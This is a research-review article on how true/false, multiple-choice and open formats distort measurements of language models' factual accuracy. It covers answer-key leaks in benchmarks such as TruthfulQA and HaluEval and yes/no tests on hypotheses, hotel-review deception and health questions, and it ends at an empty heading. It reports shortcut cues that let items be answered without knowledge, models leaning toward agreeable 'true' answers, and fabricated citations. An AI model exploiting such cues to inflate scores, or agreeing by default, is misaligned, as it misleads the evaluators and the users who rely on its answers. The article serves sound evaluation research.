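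Some of the errors came from single words. The official answer to "The Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal" is false, because in Scrum the commitment is compulsory, but all three models answered true with every prompt. Their answer is defensible, since something that must happen is also possible. Another statement called the Product Owner the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders, which is officially false because the whole team shares that responsibility. In a multiple-choice question, a better option could have shown the models how strictly to read "might" or "main", but a true/false item has no other options to compare.

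### The same problem as a short-answer and a true/false question

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) posed each of 300 school maths problems and 300 logic puzzles as a short-answer question, a multiple-choice question, and a true/false question that proposed either the right answer or a wrong one. The problems tested reasoning rather than factual knowledge.

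The table shows the results for the maths problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Short answer | True/false, right answer proposed | True/false, wrong answer proposed | Balanced accuracy on true/false | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 75.7% | 96.7% | 86.2% | 72.3% |
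| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 58.7% | 98.3% | 10.0% | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.0% | 47.7% | 37.0% | 42.3% | −15.3% |

Before correction, three of the five models scored higher on true/false questions than on short-answer questions. After correction, all five scored lower on true/false, although the difference for GPT-4o was less than two points. The logic puzzles gave the same result for every model except Llama-3-8B, which scored 65% on true/false after correction and 54% on short answers.

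The models often chose "true" or "false" before solving the problem, which helps explain the low corrected scores. The researchers also checked the models' working by hand. When the proposed answer was wrong, GPT-3.5 rejected it on 97% of the maths problems, but its working was correct on only 79%, almost the same as its short-answer score. The wrong answers were random numbers with as many digits as the right one, so even a faulty calculation would usually rule them out.

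In the study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems was 75.67% when the prompt asked for "True or False" but 49.00% when it asked for "Yes or No". This is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-3.5 was already old when the researchers tested it in late 2024. The figures also cover only the questions that proposed the right answer, so GPT-3.5 may have become more likely to say no, which would have raised its accuracy on questions that proposed a wrong one. When the prompt told the model to solve the problem first, its accuracy was almost the same for "True or False" (80.33%) and "Yes or No" (80.00%).

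### The same problem with the options shown or hidden

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares multiple choice with open answers on 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science. In one condition, the model chose from four lettered options; in the other, it had to write a program that calculated the answer, with no options shown. The study tests rival explanations more thoroughly than most comparisons of formats, but it doesn't cover yes/no questions or factual recall.

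GPT-5.5 scored 73.5%, after correction for guessing, when it was shown the multiple-choice options and 53.0% when they were hidden. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 84.1% with the options shown and 45.8% with them hidden. These were the smallest and largest gaps among six models, at 20.5 and 38.3 points, though the multiple-choice scores for three of the models came from an earlier paper.

The gap might arise because open answers faced a stricter standard, since a small rounding error might not matter when choosing between options. The researchers therefore accepted any calculated answer within 20% of the correct value, and the figures above include that allowance. They also found faults in the answer keys for 19 of the 67 templates that generated the problems. Without those templates, the gap shrank to between 12 and 27 points. Having to write a program could also have lowered scores, but on a separate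 set of problems, each of the stronger models scored within about three points of its prose result when it answered in code. For the weakest models, coding may still explain some of the gap.

The models' replies showed how the options helped. A model would often calculate the same wrong value with and without options, then pick the closest option when it had them. The correction for guessing can't remove this advantage, because it assumes that a model without the answer chooses blindly. On a yes/no question, a model that had calculated a wrong value would probably answer no regardless of the value in the question, so it would get true items wrong and false items right.

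Showing the options also seems to help with general knowledge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on 50 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and reports accuracy 9.2 points higher with options than without. Guessing may account for some of that difference, since the figure is not corrected for it. On ten questions labelled "AI factual recall", the one-point difference was not significant, but ten questions are too few to rule out an effect.

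### The same fact as an open question and a true/false check

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, made the comparison most relevant to factual accuracy. They tested models from OpenAI and Google on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, they asked one open question and two true/false questions, one with the right value and one with an altered value. Another model graded the open answers against the recorded values, a method called answer matching.

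The table gives averages over the three subjects, with reasoning effort set to low. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Open questions | True/false, balanced accuracy | True/false, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
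| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

Before correction, true/false accuracy was 18 to 39 points higher than open accuracy. After correction, the two were within four points of each other for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which scored below chance on true/false.

The two formats can give similar averages without measuring the same thing. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only 50% of the time when asked an open question, but it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, or 68% after correction for guessing, which suggests it recognised some scores it couldn't produce. Since its two overall averages are almost equal, its corrected true/false accuracy must have been lower than its open-question accuracy on some other questions.

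The choice of false items also affects the result. In a further test on the US song charts, Davidson and colleagues asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. Models were better at rejecting a wrong song picked at random from the top ten than one that had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. More obvious false items would have made true/false questions look easier relative to open questions.

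More reasoning barely changed the scores on open questions, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements. At medium rather than low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini accepted more true statements (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%).

Several models declined some of the open questions, and GPT-5.4 nano declined most of those on the less widely covered subjects, but no model declined a true/false question. The true/false answers alone would therefore have given no sign that GPT-5.4 nano could identify questions it could not answer correctly.

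### Why recognising and producing an answer can come apart

For several years, researchers have compared how well models produce answers with how well they judge them. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) proposed asking a model a question and then asking it whether its own answer was correct. *RankAlign* (2025) extends the comparison to a range of candidate answers and measures how closely the model's log-odds of writing each candidate correlate with its log-odds of answering yes to it.

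Davidson and colleagues studied how the difference arises by training eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could produce the answers. They also kept that ability longer when the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts. A yes/no test can therefore give a model credit for a fact it has only partly learned or partly forgotten.

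A fact can also be harder to produce when the question reverses the order in which a text mentions two things. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the text names Oasis first, the question "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" follows its order, while "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" reverses it.

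In tests by Calderon and colleagues, when GPT-5 wasn't allowed to reason first, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could reproduce in their original context. With four options to choose from, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and harder for none. Seeing the answer seems to provide a cue that the reversed question lacks. The yes/no question "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk?" names both the band and the venue, so it should help in the same way, although the researchers didn't test yes/no questions.

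A model's ranking of answers can also differ between yes/no and open-ended questions because some correct answers are much more common in writing than others. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question to which helium and oganesson are both correct answers. A model is far more likely to write "helium", but it should say yes to either. Even an ideal model would therefore rank answers differently in the two formats.

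A model can also give the right answer to a question but reject that answer when asked whether it is true. In the logic puzzles set by Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 82% of the short-answer questions correctly, but accepted the right answer as true only 68% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 53% and 16%. Both models rejected more than 90% of the wrong answers, so a tendency to answer "false" probably explains much of the difference.

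Outdated facts can have a similar effect. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and new answers as true. The new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong. If a yes/no test used the old answer as a false item, these models would get that item wrong even though they answer the open question correctly.

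In multiple choice, a tempting wrong option can also lead a model away from an answer it could have produced. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five models on their understanding of long recordings, asking each question both in an open format and as multiple choice. When each model's pair of answers to a question is counted as one case, 19% of cases were right only in multiple choice and 6% only in the open format. (About 39% of the open answers were partly right, and these percentages count them as neither right nor wrong.) On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when it was listed.

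## Audits of test items: right answers without the question

A model can also beat chance when a test's right answers look different from its wrong ones. If the true statements tended to be longer than the false ones, a program that only counted words would beat chance without knowing any facts. Researchers look for such cues by withholding information the test is meant to require, such as the question, and checking whether a simple program can still find the right answers.

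With multiple-choice items, the auditor hides the question and gives a classifier only the candidate answers. The classifier learns from some of the labelled items and predicts the answers to the rest, so it can't succeed by memorising. Hiding the question doesn't work for yes/no items, because "yes" and "no" look the same on every item. The auditor instead gives the classifier only features of the question or statement that have no bearing on the right answer, such as its length.

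A classifier that beats chance proves that the items contain cues to the answer, but not that any particular model uses them. In the HaluEval test, for example, a model reads a question and a candidate answer and judges whether the answer is hallucinated. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja report in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a rule calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination was right on 93.3% of HaluEval's question-answering items. GPT-3.5 was right on 62.6%, so it can't have been relying much on length.

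### TruthfulQA and its multiple-choice versions

Auditors have studied TruthfulQA more closely than most tests. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to draw out falsehoods that models learn because people often repeat them. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. They tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

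Lin and colleagues' main task was open-ended, with people judging the answers, but the researchers also reused their reference answers for multiple choice. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes the two usual versions. In MC1, one option is true, and the model's choice is the option it gives the highest log-probability. In MC2, several options may be true, and the score is the share of probability the model gives to the true ones. The researchers originally calculated the probability of each answer separately, so the prompt never listed the options together. None of the models they tested did significantly better than random guessing.

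Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that evaluators later began to print all the MC1 options in the prompt and ask the model to pick one. This let models compare the options. Many were paraphrases of each other, because the researchers had wanted to cover the different ways a model might word an answer. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Since these mean the same thing and only one option can be right, both must be wrong.

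Turner analysed 256 MC1 questions using two tricks for guessing the answer without seeing the question: eliminating any option that implies another option, and picking the odd one out. A simple decision tree guesses from the options left by whichever trick leaves fewer. In theory, it would be right 79.6% of the time without the question, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and about 60% for GPT-4 at its release. The 79.6% figure depends on Turner's own labelling of the options and may be slightly too high because of a logical error in that labelling. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the options instead, also without the question, the tree scored 66.6%.

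### The two-option replacement

After seeing a draft of Turner's audit, Evans and colleagues released a new version in January 2025 with one right and one wrong option per question. With only two options, a model can't find the answer by eliminating paraphrases or picking the odd one out. They chose each wrong answer by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in format and length. They dropped 27 questions that had no suitable wrong answer, leaving 790.

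Evans and colleagues thought the old scores were probably still valid. Models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated, and nearly every model did better on the two-option version. They argued that if the extra options had been giving away the answer, capable models should have done better on the old version.

The second argument is weaker than it looks because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% on the new version but only about 61% on the old one. Even if it used Turner's tricks to get almost half of the remaining questions right on the old version, it would still score lower there. The comparison makes it unlikely that models use the tricks heavily, but they may still use them moderately. Evans and colleagues recommend the new version anyway, since future models might exploit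 the old one.

### Six surface features

The new version has cues of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each of its 1,580 answers by six features:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average word length
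- the number of different words divided by the total

A logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715 (chance is 0.5). Both answers to a question were kept together when the data was split for training and testing. Under the usual correction for guessing, this classifier would be counted as knowing 38% of the answers, although it has no factual knowledge.

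Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. Labeling an answer true only if it opens with a negation would be right about 60% of the time. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592.

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other datasets. The table shows the ones most relevant to factual accuracy.

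| Test | Text behind the features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | Candidate answer | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Candidate answer | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Candidate answer | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| FEVER | Claim | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | Question without its passage | 61.8% | 0.525 |

BoolQ shows why the AUC is a better guide to leaks than accuracy. Always answering yes would match its accuracy of 61.8%, so that figure is not evidence of a leak. Its AUC is near chance, which makes sense because nobody had to invent false items for BoolQ. In HaluEval and MedHallu, a language model wrote the false answers. HaluEval's false answers average 11.2 words, against 2.3 for the true ones, and the AUC falls to 0.544 without the features related to length. MedHallu pairs conclusions from PubMedQA with invented alternatives. Its results depend less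 on length, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710.

Such flaws can spread when items from one test are reused in another. HaluBench, a later hallucination test, has 14,900 items, 10,000 of them from HaluEval. The six features give an AUC of 0.971 on those 10,000 items.

### Pruning the pairs that leak

Namjoo and colleagues also propose a way to clean a test by removing the pairs that contribute most to the leak. Each pair *i* gets a score:

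$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}.$$

Here Δ*z* is the right answer's value on feature *f* minus the wrong answer's, in standard deviations. The bar marks its average over all pairs, and *β* is the classifier's weight for *f*. The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the average and 0 otherwise. A pair therefore gets a high score if its right answer starts with "No" and its wrong answer has no negation. If only the wrong answer contains a negation, the negation features add nothing.

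The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose the highest acceptable AUC, which was 0.53 for the published version.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the classifier, recalculate the scores and repeat until the AUC is no higher than the limit.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC over the limit, until no more can.

Refitting matters, because removing pairs in a fixed order never got the AUC below 0.583. The full procedure kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. On the 476 pairs, the six features give an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUC of 0.528.

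The drawback, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, is that "no" is often the natural answer to a question about a myth. Pruning kept only 6 of the 22 pairs about superstitions and 3 of the 16 about nutrition, but 78 of the 100 in the general category of misconceptions, so the cleaned test covers a different mix of false beliefs. In a yes/no test of myths, the same problem would show up as an unbalanced base rate.

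Removing items that contain one set of cues also leaves other cues in place. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov gave the model each item's options eight times, in random order and without the question, and dropped the items it got right five or more times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected from chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same test.

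### Cues or knowledge

A language model can identify the right answer without the question more often than the six features can. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on half of the new TruthfulQA with the questions removed. It chose the right option 83% of the time on the other half. It also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of the commonsense test HellaSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag itself.

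The 83% reflects facts Qwen3-4B learned in training as well as surface cues. For example, the false answer to a TruthfulQA question about eating watermelon seeds is that you grow watermelons in your stomach, which can be rejected without seeing the question. The six features don't capture such knowledge, so the 68.9%, though lower, is clearer evidence of a flaw in the items.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three exam-style tests and read samples of the written reasoning to see how they answered without the question. Some models used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed what the question had been. On grade-school science items where a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83%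 of the time when its answer was right and 9% of the time when its answer was wrong. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

There is some direct evidence that models learn the cues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that single words and word pairs in the prompts predicted the answers on several benchmarks, and that some model families may be relying on them. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using the TruthfulQA answers as examples of true and false text. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 26.7% after training on all 790 pairs and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. The improvement was statistically significant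 for five of the nine models. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA to detect truth may therefore be partly detecting negation, although a model that only answers the questions has had no such training.

### Whether rankings survive

Some researchers reply that inflated scores matter less if the models still rank in the right order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this case for ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image tests, so the rankings support firmer conclusions than the error rates. Rankings help someone choose between two models, but they don't measure how often a model is right.

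The best evidence for the reply comes from Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions that could share two options but have opposite answers, such as "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the question can't beat 50% on such pairs. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on the 820 paired questions as on the original data, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). A model that relied much more than the others on cues in the options would have dropped in the ranking, and none dropped markedly.

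The cleaned TruthfulQA gives a similar result. Across 14 open models, scores on the 476 pairs and on the full test had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.915. Random sets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so pruning may have changed the order slightly more than random deletion would. The models ranged from a distilled version of GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and models that far apart in ability should keep roughly the same order on almost any reasonable test. The correlation is weaker evidence about whether two closely matched models would swap places.

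Rankings are also less reliable if some models are much better than others at exploiting the options. Ovcharov tested 18 models on the filtered judges' exam without the questions, then subtracted what each gained from favouring a particular answer position. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 points above, while 14 of the models were within about three points of chance.

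Chandak and colleagues found that rankings changed when models had to answer in their own words. On questions from two hard exam-style benchmarks, several open models dropped in the rankings and some of OpenAI's smaller chat models rose. Hiding the answer options removes any cues they contain, but it also requires models to produce answers rather than recognise them. Either change could have affected the rankings.

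## True/false tests of chatbots and models as judges of claims

Several research groups have tested how well chatbots judge whether a claim is true. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses was true or false. The hypotheses came from 127 open-access articles published in nine marketing and management journals since 2021, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the article's finding. The researchers submitted each hypothesis ten times with the same prompt, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

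ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025. On the hypotheses the studies had failed to support, it was right only 13.6% of the time in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. After adjusting the 2025 result for chance, Cicek and colleagues reported an effective accuracy of about 60%, a figure they attribute to Cohen's kappa.

### What the 80% amounts to

The 60% figure assumes chance accuracy of 50%, since (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. This correction for guessing equals kappa only in special cases, such as a balanced test. The paper doesn't give the share of supported hypotheses, but its other figures imply a minimum for it. The calculations that follow are not in the paper.

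Let *π* be the share of hypotheses that the studies supported. ChatGPT can't have been right on more than all of these, and it was right on 16.4% of the rest, so

$$0.80 \le \pi + 0.164\,(1-\pi), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi \ge \frac{0.636}{0.836} \approx 0.76.$$

At least 76% of the hypotheses were therefore supported, so always answering "true" would have scored at least 76%. ChatGPT's balanced accuracy was at most 58%, the average of a perfect 100% on supported hypotheses and its 16.4% on unsupported ones. Its kappa was at most about 0.23. Both figures would be lower if more than 76% of the hypotheses were supported.

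| Share supported | Score for always "true" | ChatGPT on supported hypotheses | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 76% | 100% | 58% | 0.23 |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 56% | 0.16 |
| 85% | 85% | 91% | 54% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 52% | 0.03 |

The hypotheses were the same in both years, so always answering "true" would have scored at least 76% in 2024 as well. GPT-3.5 scored 76.5%, at most half a point better, and its kappa was at most 0.13.

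The improvement between the two years is also weak evidence of a better ability to tell true from false. Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses rose by 2.8 points, but these made up less than a quarter of the total, so they contributed at most 0.7 of the 3.5 points gained. The rest came from answering "true" to more of the supported hypotheses.

Cicek and colleagues found that ChatGPT did best on mediation hypotheses (A affects C by way of B), averaging 9.29 correct answers out of 10. It averaged 8.17 on simple effects and 7.35 on moderation hypotheses (the effect of A on C depends on B). They conclude that the model is weak at conditional reasoning. But a program that always answered "true" would also score lowest on moderation hypotheses if the published studies supported those least often, and the paper doesn't report what share of each type was supported.

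Reporting accuracy on true and false items separately would have avoided most of these problems. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) does this for definitions of technical terms and also divides the false definitions by how the researchers altered them.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

Cicek and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the hypotheses in 2025, up from 80.2% in 2024. The 2025 figure combines the 72.9% it got right every time and the 13.9% it got wrong every time. In their abstract, they call its consistency poor because it gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. But it was wrong all ten times on just over half of those, so those errors reflect inaccuracy rather than inconsistency.

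Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, also mixes up accuracy and consistency. As evidence of inconsistency, it says that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately", but it leaves out that 86.8% of the hypotheses got the same answer every time. It quotes Cicek as saying that several cases had five "true" answers and five "false" ones. Such cases show real instability, but only 13.2% of the hypotheses, about 95 of the 719, had any mixture of answers.

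The release also says that accuracy was "60% better than random chance in both years". This is correct for 2025 as a relative comparison, because 80% is 1.6 times 50%, but the same calculation gives 53% for 2024. Both figures greatly overstate how well ChatGPT distinguished supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

The paper advises asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, which tests consistency rather than accuracy. About 20% of all answers in 2025 were wrong, and hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong every time account for 13.9 percentage points of that. Repeating the question would therefore have given no warning of about 70% of the errors. Taking the majority answer would have been right on at most 82% of the hypotheses, little better than the roughly 80% accuracy of single answers.

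### Agreeableness or a sensible guess

Cicek and colleagues attribute the many "true" answers to a strong predisposition to confirm whatever statement the model receives. A model without this predisposition could have given the same answers. If at least 76% of published hypotheses are supported, the odds that any one is supported are more than three to one before considering its content. A well-informed forecaster who had to pick one answer should say "false" only when the evidence against a hypothesis outweighs those odds. For most hypotheses it wouldn't, because researchers choose hypotheses that existing theory makes plausible.

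Surveys of the literature suggest that a high share of supported hypotheses is normal. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* cites a count of 4,656 papers in which the share supporting their main hypothesis rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined 2,434 papers and found positive results more often in the softer sciences. Both surveys measured the share of papers with positive results, and Fanelli counted partial support as positive. The articles in the ChatGPT test had between five and six hypotheses each, so the share of individual hypotheses that were supported could be lower.

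The two explanations predict different answers to reversed hypotheses. An agreeable model would say "true" to both "Humorous adverts increase trust" and "Humorous adverts reduce trust", while a model guessing from theory would accept one and reject the other. Cicek and colleagues did not include reversed versions. The rewording experiments on other models mostly found a lean towards "no" on questions with a right answer, so a general habit of saying yes is less likely to be the whole explanation, though both explanations could be true.

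A model could also be too optimistic because it learns from a literature in which failures are scarce. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this by giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking for the probability of success, and comparing the estimates with the outcomes. Unlike true/false answers, these estimates could distinguish a reasonable expectation of success from an inflated one.

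A small medical study found a similar pattern. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 17 causal claims, such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported, so always answering yes would score 65%. Seven of the models accepted all 11. Five of these rejected only one of the six unsupported claims, so they scored 71%, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. The best model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected three. GPT-4o also rejected three, but it accepted only six of the supported claims and scored 53%, worse than always answering yes.

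The prompt encouraged a yes by telling the model to imagine being a medical researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis. There were only six unsupported claims, so one answer changes a model's accuracy on them by 17 points, and the differences between the models mean little.

In the same study, the number of correct verdicts was a poor guide to whether a model's citations were real. Models that answered yes had to cite up to three papers. Mistral and Gemini Pro each judged 12 of the 17 claims correctly. Of the 48 papers Gemini Pro cited, 28 existed, while none of Mistral's 46 did.

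### When the answer key is uncertain

Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a supported hypothesis isn't necessarily true and an unsupported one isn't necessarily false. The second point matters most for the 16.4%, because a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. Some of the "false" hypotheses may therefore be true, and ChatGPT may have lost points for saying so.

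Some supported hypotheses may also be weaker than they look. Social Science Space's *Are There Questionable Research Practices in Management Research?* (2014) reprints the abstract of an article on the "Chrysalis Effect", in which researchers change their hypotheses to fit the data, or the data to fit their hypotheses. A hypothesis written after the results are known will match them whether or not it holds elsewhere.

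Errors in an answer key don't necessarily lower a model's score. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a language model predicted which of two versions had won in business A/B tests. Of 336 results listed with a winner in the test catalogue, 148 were not statistically significant when the researchers recalculated them. The model agreed more with these doubtful labels than with the reliable ones. On 150 significant results, its agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.26. The paper's explanation is that the model and the people who picked the winners had absorbed the same folk wisdom about what ought to win. ChatGPT may similarly agree with published hypotheses partly because it has learned the theories that inspired them.

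The test also mixes knowledge with prediction. Most of the articles were probably not in GPT-3.5's training data, which ended in September 2021 according to Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025) in *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*. The journals published the hypotheses from 2021 onwards, so GPT-3.5 had to predict many of the findings. Cicek and colleagues did not test human experts on the hypotheses, so it isn't clear what a good score on such predictions would be.

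### Judging honesty instead of facts

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested whether models can detect lies in hotel reviews. It gave eight models 100 honest reviews and 100 deceptive ones, and asked them whether each writer was lying or telling the truth. With three prompts, this produced 4,800 judgements. The models had no way to check the hotel, and a deceptive review can contain accurate statements, so the results don't show how often a model accepts false facts.

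Barkett and colleagues compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models from the same companies. Their main measure was "truth-bias", the share of all reviews that a model calls truthful. It averaged 59.3% for the reasoning models and 71.0% for the others. The researchers suggest that working through intermediate steps interrupts the tendency to believe.

The result depends on which models are averaged. The averages exclude o4-mini, a reasoning model that classified 88.5% of the reviews as truthful, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a non-reasoning model that classified 42% as truthful. Including both reverses the result, with reasoning models classifying 66.6% of reviews as truthful and non-reasoning models 63.8%. Even among the three original pairs, DeepSeek's reasoning model had a much higher truth-bias than its non-reasoning counterpart (78.7% against 55.3%). With all eight models included,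 the reasoning models are still more accurate, at about 61% against 55%.

Averaged over the three prompts, GPT-4.1 was right 57% of the time and o3 69.5%. But their sensitivity, calculated as *d′* from the published rates, was almost identical, at 1.06 and 1.04. GPT-4.1 called nearly every honest review truthful and most of the deceptive ones too, so most of its disadvantage in accuracy came from its bias toward answering "truthful". The *d′* for GPT-4.1 is imprecise because the model misjudged only one to three honest reviews per prompt.

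One prompt told the models that exactly half of the reviews were deceptive, but GPT-4.1 still called 85% truthful. A sensible guess about the base rate therefore can't explain its answers, though it might explain ChatGPT's answers about business hypotheses. Barkett and colleagues describe this kind of imbalance as sycophancy. That seems a poor fit, since sycophancy usually means agreeing with the user, and the user in this test had expressed no opinion about the reviews.

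### Yes/no questions about health

Health questions are closer to what people ask chatbots. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested seven models on 150 yes/no questions from a research competition on health misinformation, such as "Does wearing masks prevent COVID-19?", and allowed them to reply only "yes" or "no". The correct answers reflect medical consensus. The models were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 70% for results from four search engines.

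Much of that gap comes from the format. Many search results didn't answer the question, and the researchers counted these as failures. Of the results that did answer, 80% to 90% were correct. The models had to answer every question and could gain from guessing. The researchers also simulated a user who skips pages without an answer and believes the first answer they find. This user still generally did worse than the models, partly because some searches never produced an answer.

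Small changes to the prompt could greatly affect accuracy. On the 50 questions from 2022, an older model, text-davinci-002, scored 76% when given only the question and 48% when the prompt began by saying that the user was a non-expert looking for medical advice online. GPT-4 scored between 86% and 88% on the same questions with all three prompts, but fell to 68% on the 2021 questions with a prompt that described a committee of medical experts.

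To understand the failures, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues took the questions that every model had got wrong and let the models answer at length. Some answers contradicted medical consensus. For example, GPT-4 suggested that evening primrose oil may help with eczema. Other answers showed a problem with the question. Models answered no to "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?" and warned against swallowing it, but the answer key listed yes because bleach disinfects surfaces. One model wrote that ankle braces alone do not heal a fracture but can support the ankle and ease pain. The yes/no test had marked all of these as the same kind of error, although a patient would be worse off believing the first than the others.

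Such a test can quickly become too easy. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions from the same competition to 11 chatbots in May 2025. They replaced the COVID-19 questions with older ones on other subjects. The chatbots answered in their own words, and two reviewers judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. Accuracy was 95.3% in English and 93.8% in Chinese. On the 50 questions from 2022, asked in English without further context, all 11 chatbots scored between 94% and 100%. In the earlier study, GPT-4 had scored 86% on these questions and GPT-3.5 76%.

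Better models only partly explain the higher scores. The newer chatbots could explain their answers, six had web search turned on, and the questions and answers had been public for years. Wu and colleagues also did not check the competition's answers against current evidence. They warn that scores above 90% make it hard to distinguish between models.

They also tried a prompt that asked for a yes or no but allowed "I do not know", and accuracy in English fell to 91.5%. Since the reviewers marked "I do not know" as wrong, some of the fall may be due to more cautious answers rather than more false ones. The prompt also differed in length and framing, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

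### What the results mean for everyday use

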